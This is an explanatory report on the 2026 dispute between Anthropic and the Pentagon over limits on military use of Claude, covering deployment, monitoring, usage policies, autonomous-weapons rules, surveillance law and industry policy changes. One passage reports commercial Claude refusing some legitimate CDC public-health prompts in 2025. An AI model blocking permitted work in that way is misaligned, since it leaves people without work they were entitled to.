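# Anthropic, the Pentagon and the military contracts of AI companies

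## How an AI model reaches the military, and where limits on its use can sit

In March 2026 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) designated the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that lets it exclude a supplier from sensitive systems on national security grounds. Anthropic had refused to drop its bans on military use of its AI model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack. The Pentagon, which since September 2025 also calls itself the Department of War, wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses, with no further limits from the supplier. Anthropic sued, and in August 2026 Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled the designation unlawful in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*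 (2026). A month later the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation, which rests on a different statute.

Former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in San Francisco in 2021. The company sells Claude, publishes research on the risks and social effects of AI, and campaigns for AI safety, often through its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Claude is a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from enormous amounts of text. It answers written requests, called prompts, with prose, computer code or analysis. With tools such as a database or a web browser, it can also carry out tasks with many steps with little supervision. US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024.

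### From developer to military user

A member of the public who uses Claude sends a prompt over the internet to computers that Anthropic operates or rents. Classified networks have no connection to the public internet, so for soldiers and analysts to use the model there, it has to run on computers inside the network.

Anthropic supplies the trained model itself, Claude, which is essentially a very large file of numbers. It goes either to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor, a company that contracts directly with the government and may build other companies' products into its own. The most important prime contractor in this dispute is Palantir, a data-analysis firm. The US military uses Palantir's Maven Smart System to bring intelligence together and plan strikes. A cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services runs the model on machines the government has approved for the purpose, and military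 users work with Claude through the contractor's software.

The government checks both the company and the model. A Pentagon security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. Before a new Claude model goes into military use, the cloud provider and the Pentagon test it with prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with baselines and human responses. The California court found that Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests.

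Once the model is deployed, Anthropic has little control over it. According to undisputed evidence, the company cannot see the prompts and cannot access, alter or shut down the model. The Pentagon's original case for the designation relied on Anthropic keeping some kind of backdoor access, but the government had backed away from that claim by the time of the August ruling. The model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software. To change it, the company has to train a new model. Anthropic still decides how to train that next version, which goes through testing again and replaces the old one entirely.

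### Training, monitoring and contract

A developer can try to prevent some uses of its model through the model's training, through software that monitors its use, or through a usage policy, the rules customers accept on what they may use the model for. The ordinary commercial version of Claude has all three. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic built for national security customers, which has weaker protections.

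Developers can build limits into a model through training, by rewarding some answers and discouraging others until the model usually declines, for example, to help design a pathogen. Such a limit stays in place even when the model runs on a network that nobody from the company can enter. But it is not guaranteed to hold, since models sometimes behave in ways that their trainers did not intend. Training is also poorly suited to enforcing Anthropic's two limits. A request to match two lists of names looks much the same whether the lists come from a payroll office or a surveillance programme, and a model given only the request has little information to tell the two apart.

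Monitoring software runs outside the model and checks the traffic. On commercial Claude, it can detect harmful activity in real time and in some cases intervene. Claude Gov has a reduced version, which gives each prompt a risk score and records it. According to the court's undisputed findings, Anthropic does not receive those scores, and this version cannot intervene or affect the model's behaviour.

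One practical reason for building a separate government version was that commercial safeguards can block legitimate work. In 2025, commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Disease research can look a lot like the misuse those safeguards are meant to catch. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem, but a military customer would not want to discover such a refusal during an operation.

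The remaining limit is Anthropic's usage policy. By January 2026, the Pentagon's platform partners had accepted a version that was looser than the commercial one and permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. This version had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court found the policy to be "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic has no technical means to enforce, and found that the company cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses the model. If a military unit broke the rules, Anthropic could protest, go to court or stop supplying new models, but it would first have to find out, probably from the contractor, the press or the Pentagon itself.

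The clause still had some value. Government lawyers and contracting officers read terms of use, and a clear prohibition gives an official a reason to refuse. The Pentagon evidently thought the words mattered, or at least objected in principle to a supplier setting them.

Since then the President has left less room for technical limits. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, instructs national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system on which a mission depends, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Monitoring software that let the supplier block uses of the system would plainly conflict with that. It is less clear whether a contractual promise alone counts as an ability to "prevent use", though the memorandum also tells agencies to end contracts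 with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

### Lethal autonomous warfare and Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon has had a rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the version in force when the dispute broke out, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

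A missile that a pilot fires at a particular aircraft, and that then steers itself, is semi-autonomous because the pilot chose the target. A drone ordered to patrol a valley and destroy any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because a type of tank does not count as a specific target group, although a particular formation of enemy tanks would. The drone is still autonomous if an operator can watch it on a screen and stop it, as long as it can pick its target and fire without further input.

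The directive's central requirement is that designers build both kinds of weapon so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Around this stand more concrete duties:

- The military must test the weapon under realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts.
- The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended, and otherwise break off or ask the operator for further input.
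- Lawyers must review it for consistency with the law of war.
- Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development, and of three again before they enter service. One of the approvals before development belongs to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, the post that Emil Michael, who negotiated with Amodei for the Pentagon, held in 2026.

Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including semi-autonomous ones and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting down incoming missiles and similar threats. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, covers a provision on notification of these waivers.

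The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that US policy does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, found that people inside and outside the Pentagon had also misread the policy as a ban. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the 2023 revision of the directive, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

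"Human judgment" is also a looser standard than it sounds. In a separate paper on the Anthropic dispute, the Congressional Research Service (2026) explained that a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. The standard does not require a human in the loop for each attack. The think tank CNAS (2023) noted that the 2023 revision left the wording unchanged and that it had long been central to the American position in United Nations talks.

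Anthropic's limit is therefore stricter than the Pentagon's rule. A drone that hunts tanks on its own could pass every review, comply with the law of war and still be prohibited by Anthropic's usage policy. Anthropic's stated reason was that it did not believe Claude could yet do such work reliably, given the harm a mistake would cause.

However, much military AI is subject to neither the directive's senior review nor Anthropic's limit. The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities or to systems that are not weapons, and its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon explicitly includes software that finds potential targets, brings them to an operator's attention and ranks the ones selected. A language model that sifts intelligence and proposes a list of targets would not need senior review for doing so, as long as a person chooses the targets. It would not breach Anthropic's limit either,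 no matter how quickly the person approves the list.

The directive is also department policy, not an act of Congress, so the Pentagon can rewrite it. A supplier that accepts "all lawful uses" and relies on the directive for any other limits is therefore relying on rules its customer can change. The White House's June memorandum ordered an update within 90 days, which put the deadline in early September 2026, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for updating the existing definitions rather than replacing them, at a time when there was no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

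### Surveillance of Americans and purchased data

American law has no single rule against mass surveillance, and no statute defines it. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, so the government usually needs a warrant to tap a telephone or search a home. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 requires a court order for most intelligence wiretaps of people in the United States. In 2015 Congress stopped the National Security Agency, the Pentagon's electronic intelligence service, from using that act to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts the files that federal agencies may keep on how people exercise their freedom of speech, with several exceptions, including one for law enforcement.

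These laws mostly govern how the government obtains information by force or by stealth, and apply much less to information it buys. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people generally lose constitutional protection for records they hand to a bank or telephone company. It made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which requires police to get a warrant before obtaining a long history of a phone's location from the phone company. The Court did not rule on location data for sale. Telephone and internet companies may not simply give customer records to the government, but data brokers, who gather information from phone apps, advertisers and public registers, are generally free to do so.

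Pentagon agencies have used this opening. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in January 2021 that it bought phone location data, including from devices in the United States, and that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for purchases. It said its staff needed special permission to search the U.S. data and had received it five times in two and a half years. The National Security Agency confirmed in December 2023 that it bought records of Americans' internet connections, though not the content. The House of Representatives passed a bill in April 2024 to require a court order for many such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it.

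In an invented example, a broker sells an agency a file of phone locations that identifies each phone only by a code. One phone spends its nights at a certain house and its weekdays at a high school. The county's property register lists two owners for that house, and the school's website lists one of them as a chemistry teacher, which gives the agency a name for the phone's code. The state voter file adds her age and, in many states, her party, and the public register of campaign donations shows whom she has given money to. The location file also shows that her phone was at a demonstration on a Saturday in May, and that it spends every Tuesday evening in a church hall at the hour when an addiction support group meets. Two other phones often leave the hall with hers. From records that anyone could look up or buy, the agency has learned her name, employer, politics, probable medical history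 and some of her friends, and on the reading of the law just described it didn't need a warrant.

A competent analyst could have done this twenty years ago, given the data. If it takes four hours per person, doing it for a million people would take four million hours, or about 2,000 analysts working for a year, and no agency would spend its staff that way. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in a 2012 case on GPS tracking that before computers, the best protection of privacy was the practical difficulty of watching people for long. Ordinary database software has already eroded that protection where records are tidy and share a common identifier. A language model can also handle untidy material, such as misspelt names and social media posts, and make inferences like the guess about the church hall. It can do this for everyone in the file at once. It will get some people wrong, and an innocent person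 may then be left with a false label that nobody checks.

Amodei raised a version of this with the Pentagon. Anthropic argues that AI allows the government to watch Americans in new ways, which current statutes do not cover, and that Claude might collect more about them than its user intended. The government answers that the law already protects Americans and that its agencies must obey it. In its June memorandum, the White House forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" with AI and requires respect for civil liberties and privacy law. But an agency that buys a location file under approved procedures and has a model turn it into a million profiles could argue that it has done nothing unauthorised or unlawful.

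## 2018 to August 2025: how AI companies wrote and loosened their rules on military work

Companies can refuse work that the law allows, as Google publicly did in 2018. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta later published rules that on paper excluded much or all military use of their models. All four companies loosened their rules between January 2024 and February 2025. Three of them and Elon Musk's xAI then won Pentagon agreements worth up to $200 million each.

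### Project Maven and Google's weapons pledge

Project Maven was a Pentagon pilot programme that used AI to interpret drone video. Google supplied software that detected and tracked vehicles and other objects in the footage and passed the results to the Pentagon. When employees objected internally, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, assured them that the software would not "operate or fly drones" and that nobody would use it to launch weapons. Google told the website Gizmodo that the technology was for "non-offensive uses only".

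Many Google employees were not satisfied, and by April 2018 more than 3,100 had signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to The New York Times' *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*. The letter, which Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* (2018) printed in full, opened with "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war". The signatories replied to Greene that her assurance excluded a few direct uses, but that once the military had the software it could easily turn it to those uses. They also rejected Microsoft's and Amazon's participation as a justification for Google's. They asked Pichai to cancel the project and to adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology".

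More than a dozen Google employees resigned over Maven, according to a Gizmodo report that the scholar Peter Asaro cited in an article supporting the protest. Google then said it would not renew the contract, AFP reported a week later in *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018).

On 7 June 2018 Pichai published a set of AI principles that included four bans. Google would not pursue AI likely to cause "overall harm", and where it saw a material risk of harm, it would proceed only if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. It ruled out weapons and other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly facilitate injury. It also ruled out technology for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms", and technology whose purpose contravened widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.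 Pichai said Google would still work with governments and armed forces in areas including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

This was less than the employees had asked for, and the wording left room for disagreement even about Maven. Software that finds vehicles in drone footage injures nobody itself, and its main purpose might be to save analysts' time, but an officer could use the results to choose a target a minute later. People can reasonably disagree on whether that "directly" facilitates injury, and Google would decide. Pichai called the principles "concrete standards", but the business magazine Fortune headlined its report *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence in Weapons, Surveillance* (Kelleher, 2018).

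In September 2022, Google workers and Palestinian activists cited Google's principles in opposing Project Nimbus, a contract to supply cloud computing and AI tools to the Israeli government. Google kept the contract, and a spokesperson said the project served everyday government work such as finance, healthcare and education, and was "not directed to highly sensitive or classified workloads".

### OpenAI and Meta in 2024

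OpenAI started from a much broader ban. Until 10 January 2024, its usage policy prohibited "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. Under the policy that replaced it that day, users still could not "use our service to harm yourself or others", with "develop or use weapons" as an example, but the words "military and warfare" were gone. OpenAI did not announce the deletion. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) made it public.

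OpenAI said it wanted rules that were easier to remember and apply, now that people all over the world used its tools. It also wanted to take on "national security use cases that align with our mission". It was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software that critical infrastructure relies on. A spokesperson quoted by Army Technology said it had been unclear whether the old ban on "military" uses allowed such projects.

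Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written a paper on these risks with OpenAI researchers, objected that the new policy put legality ahead of safety. She said that developing weapons and waging war are often lawful, and that language models make things up and carry biases, so military use would lead to imprecise operations and more civilian casualties. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, focused on the change from "military" to "weapons", which left OpenAI free to support military operations as long as it avoided weapons in a narrow sense. She thought that distinction would be "disingenuous", because a weapon is part of a larger system that includes command and control.

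It is unclear how much military use the old ban had prevented. In 2023 OpenAI declined to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban, and the outlet found signs that US military personnel were already using ChatGPT to speed up paperwork. The new text had more effect on what OpenAI itself could sell. A contract to process an army's procurement orders would have been hard to reconcile with a ban on "military and warfare", but is easy to reconcile with a ban on developing or using weapons. In December 2024 OpenAI went further by announcing a partnership with Anduril, a weapons manufacturer, to improve systems that defend against hostile drones. OpenAI described the work as defensive, though Suchman's point about the system around a weapon applies fairly directly to it.

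Meta, the owner of Facebook, had a similar ban. Its Llama models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them and run them on their own machines, subject to a licence. The terms prohibited uses related to "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". In November 2024 Meta left the written ban in place but made an exception for US agencies working on defence and national security and for their contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Meta cited competition with China and other rivals, and argued that the United States and its allies would be safer and more prosperous if American open models became the world standard.

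Days earlier, news outlets had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an older Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta's terms prohibited this, but the company had no practical way to stop people who already had the files. The exception therefore did little to change who could run Llama, but it allowed American contractors to use it for military work without breaking the licence.

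Computer Weekly's *Google drops pledge not to develop AI weapons* observed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all opened their systems to US defence and intelligence agencies in 2024 while still claiming not to allow their AI to harm humans. That claim is hard to defend when a model is licensed to a missile manufacturer, unless "harm" means only the act that directly injures someone.

### Anthropic's exceptions for government agencies

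Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), which took effect that September, applied the same rules to every customer. It banned using Claude to "design, market, help distribute or utilize weapons". It also banned covert surveillance, "battlefield management applications" and tracking people's location or communications without their consent. An intelligence analyst who used Claude to identify members of a foreign smuggling network would have broken these rules, even with legal authority to investigate.

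On 6 June 2024, Anthropic added an exception for governments to its rules. Its *Usage Policy* (2024) kept the ban on battlefield management and most of the other general bans, but let the company sign contracts with certain government customers that "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities". Anthropic itself had to judge that the contract's restrictions and the available safeguards were adequate to mitigate the potential harm.

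The general rule on weapons also changed slightly. The new list of forbidden actions was to "produce, modify, design, market, or distribute" weapons, and it no longer included "utilize". This may have been only a change in wording, since Anthropic still described the rule that month as covering "the design or use of weapons".

In the announcement *Expanding access to Claude for government*, Anthropic explained the first exceptions to its usage rules. Selected agencies could use Claude for "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis". Anthropic's examples were fighting human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military action early enough for diplomats to prevent it. The bans on disinformation campaigns, weapons, censorship and "malicious cyber operations" still applied to these agencies. The exceptions covered only models at level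 2 on Anthropic's own scale of AI risk, the highest level any of its models had then reached. Two of them, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet, became available to US intelligence agencies through a dedicated Amazon Web Services marketplace.

The company justified the change by citing the good that government could do with AI, from better public services to "peace and security". Amodei later argued more forcefully, in a February 2026 statement on the dispute, that using AI to defend the United States and other democracies was of "existential importance" (Anthropic, 2026). By this argument, an AI developer that worries about autocracies having powerful AI has a duty to help democracies.

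In November 2024 Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services announced a partnership to bring Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies. Claude would run in Palantir's Impact Level 6 environment, a cloud system approved for data classified up to secret. *White House officials reportedly frustrated by Anthropic's law enforcement AI limits* reports that people working on AI ethics criticised the announcement because they thought it contradicted Anthropic's stated focus on safety. The criticism has some force, because the company had prohibited battlefield uses for everyone little more than a year before. But Anthropic had never promised to stay out of defence. Its founding concern was how people develop and use AI, and a company can have that concern and still think the US government should have the technology.

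Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit, says that under the partnerships Claude would process complex data quickly, identify trends, speed up document review and help officials make decisions under time pressure. Anthropic wrote that the Claude Gov models are less likely to refuse requests about classified documents, military operations or threat analysis. Its *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), which presented these models in June 2025, includes "strategic planning and operational support" among the suggested uses.

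### What the Pentagon's version of the policy allowed

The exceptions grew after 2024. By January 2026, the uses permitted by the Pentagon's version included foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Of these, only foreign intelligence analysis was among the exceptions that Anthropic announced in June 2024. Collecting intelligence is a bigger step than analysing it, because the agency is then using Claude to help obtain information about people, not just to interpret what it already has.

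The change on cyber operations is harder to judge. In 2024 Anthropic had kept its ban on "malicious" operations, and a government that breaks into a foreign network on legal orders would presumably not call its own work malicious. The company may have allowed something new or only clarified what it had meant. For ordinary customers, it made the rules stricter. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), which took effect that September, added a section on the kinds of attacks on computers and networks that the company prohibits.

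The bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare stayed in place throughout. Anthropic wrote in its complaint that its general usage policy had also always contained both bans, though it described the second as covering lethal autonomous warfare "without human oversight".

Neither phrase appears in the general policies of 2023 and 2024. Those policies already barred customers from using Claude to build weapons or track people without consent, which also ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance programmes. The two limits became important as separate rules once Anthropic began exempting the Pentagon from the broader ones. This helps to explain why the company later defended them so stubbornly, since by then it had already lifted most of its other restrictions for the Pentagon.

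These limits were in force when Anthropic received its Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the federal government, authorised Claude for the most sensitive categories of unclassified data. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon did not at the time see the limits as a sign of a national security risk.

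### Google removes its bans

By the start of 2025 Google was the only one of the four companies that had not relaxed its published rules. On 4 February Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, announced new principles in Google's *Responsible AI*. Google had removed its list of applications it would not pursue, including the bans on weapons and surveillance, and replaced it with three broad commitments, headed "Bold Innovation", "Responsible Development and Deployment" and "Collaborative Progress, Together". Their post did not mention weapons or surveillance.

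They gave two reasons. The first was that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and governments and international bodies had since published standards. The second was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", which they thought democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments that shared democratic values to work together on AI that "protects people, promotes global growth, and supports national security".

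Google kept some constraints. It promised to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess whether a project's benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks". The 2018 principles had applied almost the same test to harmful technology in general, but had ruled out weapons and unlawful surveillance whatever the benefits. After February 2025, Google could weigh the benefits and risks of those too.

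Human rights organisations objected. Amnesty International's *Google's Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025) called the change a "dangerous precedent", and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) described the new reference to human rights as "almost meaningless". Human Rights Watch made the most useful criticism in *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025). It admitted that it did not know how far Google had followed the old principles. But employees had been able to cite them when objecting to a project, and it is much harder to accuse a company of breaking a promise to weigh benefits against risks. Human Rights Watch concluded that voluntary guidelines cannot replace enforceable law, because a company can drop them whenever it likes.

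Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, was not surprised that Google dropped the pledge, because it already sold cloud services to the US military. She told Computer Weekly that she was worried by a change of mood in the industry. Many technology companies now argued that it was unethical to stay out of military AI, and Google evidently felt it could drop the pledge without much of a backlash. In 2018, several thousand of its own employees had protested against its military work.

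### The awards of summer 2025

OpenAI was the first of the companies to announce a large Pentagon contract. On 16 June 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a pilot programme with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, worth up to $200 million. The company emphasised administration, and its examples were better access to healthcare for service members and their families, easier analysis of purchasing data, and "proactive cyber defense". Reuters' *OpenAI wins $200 million US defense contract* (2025) quoted the Pentagon as saying that OpenAI would develop prototypes for "both warfighting and enterprise domains". The two accounts are compatible, but OpenAI's did not say that the contract covered warfighting.

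On 14 July the same office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the maker of the Grok models, each with the same $200 million ceiling. Meta was not among them. The office (CDAO, 2025) described all four awards identically, saying the companies would help it develop "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas", meaning systems in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself. Doug Matty, the head of the office, said the work would benefit warfighting, intelligence, business and enterprise information systems. The office added that it was already supplying language models inside existing military platforms, including the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project that Google had left in 2018.

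Anthropic's award was a two-year "prototype other transaction agreement". Calibre Defence's *Anthropic awarded DoD agreement for frontier AI* (2025) describes this as a flexible but binding arrangement for funding research and prototypes, exempt from some of the rules for ordinary contracts. Anthropic said it would work with the Pentagon to identify where AI could help most, then build working prototypes fine-tuned on the department's data. It said it would also help defence experts anticipate how adversaries might use AI, and share technical findings and performance data.

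The $200 million was a maximum, and the companies could receive far less. *OpenAI Wins $200 Million Deal to Supply AI Tools to Defense Department* reports that OpenAI won its contract in a competition with 12 offers and that the Pentagon committed $1,999,998 at the time of the award, about one per cent of the maximum. The sums were modest for companies of this size, and access to the Pentagon was probably worth more to them than the money.

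OpenAI and Anthropic both kept their usage rules when they took on military work. OpenAI stated that every use under its contract had to be consistent with its policies, which at the time banned developing or using weapons. Anthropic listed "strict usage policies" among the qualities that made Claude suitable for sensitive national security work.

In August 2025 Anthropic and the General Services Administration announced an agreement to deliver Claude Gov to all three branches of the federal government, extending it beyond the defence and intelligence agencies to civilian departments, Congress and the courts.

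## September 2025 to February 2026: the negotiation over "all lawful uses"

A month after agreeing to deliver Claude Gov across the federal government, Anthropic was in dispute with parts of it over surveillance. Contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies had asked to use Claude for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens, and Anthropic refused to make an exception for them. Albergotti reported in *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models’ use* (2025) that two senior officials had told the news site Semafor that the refusals had deepened hostility to the company inside the Trump administration. The exceptions that Anthropic had announced in 2024 covered foreign intelligence, so they did not apply to domestic surveillance by contractors.

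Anthropic and the administration already disagreed about much besides weapons. In June 2025 Amodei had written in The New York Times against a proposal to stop states from regulating AI, and in September he criticised the administration's approach to chip exports. In October David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it exaggerated the dangers of AI to get rules that suited it. Amodei publicly rejected what he called inaccurate claims about the company, and in December he met officials and senators to try to improve relations. Officials who already saw Anthropic as a political opponent were probably quicker to see its contract terms as political.

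### GenAI.mil and the January memorandum

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial AI models. The Pentagon said Anthropic would first have to remove all its usage restrictions. It wanted to replace them with a term allowing the Pentagon, its contractors and its subcontractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses", according to the undisputed facts set out by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

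The Pentagon had until then accepted Anthropic's limits, and Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the Washington appeal, calls the change an "about-face". The Pentagon had a practical reason to want simpler terms. A platform for the whole department has far more users than a few specialised deployments, and most of those users will never read a supplier's list of forbidden uses.

Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but would not give up its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The court did not list the restrictions Anthropic agreed to drop, but they almost certainly included general bans such as the one on battlefield management, since only two limits were to remain.

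On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made the demand policy for the whole department. In his memorandum on AI strategy, he ordered officials to include an "any lawful use" provision in every contract through which the Pentagon buys AI services. The memorandum's subsection on "Responsible AI" was headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". News reports also quoted him as saying of the talks with Anthropic that the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars".

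The memorandum left Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, with much less room to compromise. In December he could in principle have agreed to an exception for one supplier, but after 9 January an exception would have contradicted his superior's order, and other AI companies could have asked for the same. Those companies were meanwhile joining the platform, and by late February, Klepper, Ott and Toropin (2026) reported, Anthropic was the only one of its peers that did not supply the Pentagon's new internal network.

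### What Amodei and Michael wrote to each other

Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. The emails became public on 30 June 2026 through one of Anthropic's lawsuits.

Amodei mostly argued from what Anthropic knew about its own product. He wrote that, based on the company's training and testing, Claude was not safe for either use. On 15 January he sent Michael a detailed explanation of Anthropic's proposed limits. He said they came from the company's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and were not meant as "second-guessing" of how the Pentagon ran its operations. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move off Claude if it decided Anthropic was the wrong supplier.

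Anthropic also wanted to keep the limits because of its values. It told the court in evidence that removing them "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Amodei made a similar case publicly in a January essay, calling for "a hard line against AI abuses within democracies" and warning of "AI-enabled totalitarianism", and he discussed the subject with The New York Times on 12 February. A Pentagon official who read the emails and the essay could reasonably conclude that better test results alone would not have persuaded Anthropic to drop the limits.

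Michael's replies became blunt. In January, after weeks of silence, he wrote that he hoped to hear Amodei's "revised POV", and Amodei repeated the two limits. Michael called them "just not workable" and offered "one more chance to align on core principles", according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). In another email he referred to "the threat environment" and asked Anthropic to trust the department and its principle of all lawful uses.

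His underlying principle was that the government, not individual technology firms, should have the final say on how the military uses AI, a person familiar with the talks told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). On this view, the Pentagon objected to a supplier having any limits at all, so it did not matter much that Anthropic had only two left or that they might be sensible.

The Next Web reported that Michael also had a possible conflict of interest, since his financial disclosures showed that he had held stock in Anthropic's competitor xAI. That is a fair reason to look closely at his conduct, but it does little to explain the Pentagon's position, because Hegseth had made that position compulsory for every AI contract.

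The emails were politer than the public argument, and the court described the private negotiations as consistently respectful. Both men complained about the "noise" in the press, and Amodei was unhappy with public statements by administration officials. In an email on 15 February, he suggested that some of Anthropic's intent had "gotten lost in the back and forth on legal language". *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) reproduces part of that email.

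### Unreliable weapons and outdated surveillance law

Anthropic defended its two limits together, but the arguments for them are quite different.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet fit for use in fully autonomous weapons. In remarks broadcast by WBUR (2026), Amodei said that today's AI systems are "nowhere near reliable enough to make fully autonomous weapons" because they have "a basic unpredictability" that nobody has solved. He added that there was "an oversight question too". He did not object to such weapons in principle, and in his statement of 26 February he accepted that they might prove critical for national defence.

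The Pentagon could reply that its Directive 3000.09 already requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons. If Claude were as unreliable as Amodei said, a weapon that depended on it should fail those tests, and Anthropic's ban would only matter for weapons that had passed. A developer might still not want to rely on the tests, because the people who train a model may know of failures that a customer's tests miss.

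The surveillance argument would apply even to a model that never made a mistake. It was mainly that the law has not caught up with AI, so an "all lawful uses" clause would permit the mass profiling of Americans from purchased data. Amodei made this point to Michael, noting that US law permits domestic surveillance.

A Pentagon official told Semafor that the department has to follow all US laws regardless of Anthropic's policy, and that the dispute had "nothing to do with surveillance and autonomous weapons being used". But Anthropic was worried about legal surveillance, which following the law would not prevent. The ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups, later supported the company on this point in a court brief, which described how much data the Pentagon and other agencies collect and the dangers of applying AI to it.

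As models become more reliable, the case against using them in weapons gets weaker, and Anthropic could one day lift that limit without contradicting itself. But better models make the surveillance problem worse, because they can extract more information from the same purchased data, and the problem will remain until Congress changes the law.

### The disputed phone call

In a memorandum of 2 March 2026 supporting the designation, Michael wrote that Anthropic had also demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Explaining this in a court declaration on 24 March, he said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a negotiating meeting on 4 December 2025 that it would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception to one of the two limits.

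A fuller version had already appeared in a news article, *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026). According to the article, Michael asked Amodei a hypothetical question in early December: if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help to stop them, would Anthropic refuse because of its rule on autonomous weapons? People familiar with the administration said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack, which outraged Michael. People familiar with Anthropic's view said the company had offered an exception for missile defence.

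Anthropic's spokesman called the administration's version "patently false" and said every draft the company proposed would have allowed missile defence and similar uses. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, swore in a declaration quoted by AIChief that neither she nor any colleague had said during the negotiations that the company wanted an approval role.

Judge Lin found no evidence in the record that Anthropic had tried to restrict operational decisions beyond the usage policy. The record includes the emails and draft contract language the two men exchanged, so a formal demand for an approval role should appear there. Someone at the December meeting may still have said something about calling Anthropic. Michael says so, Anthropic denies it, and the court cited no notes or minutes that would settle the matter.

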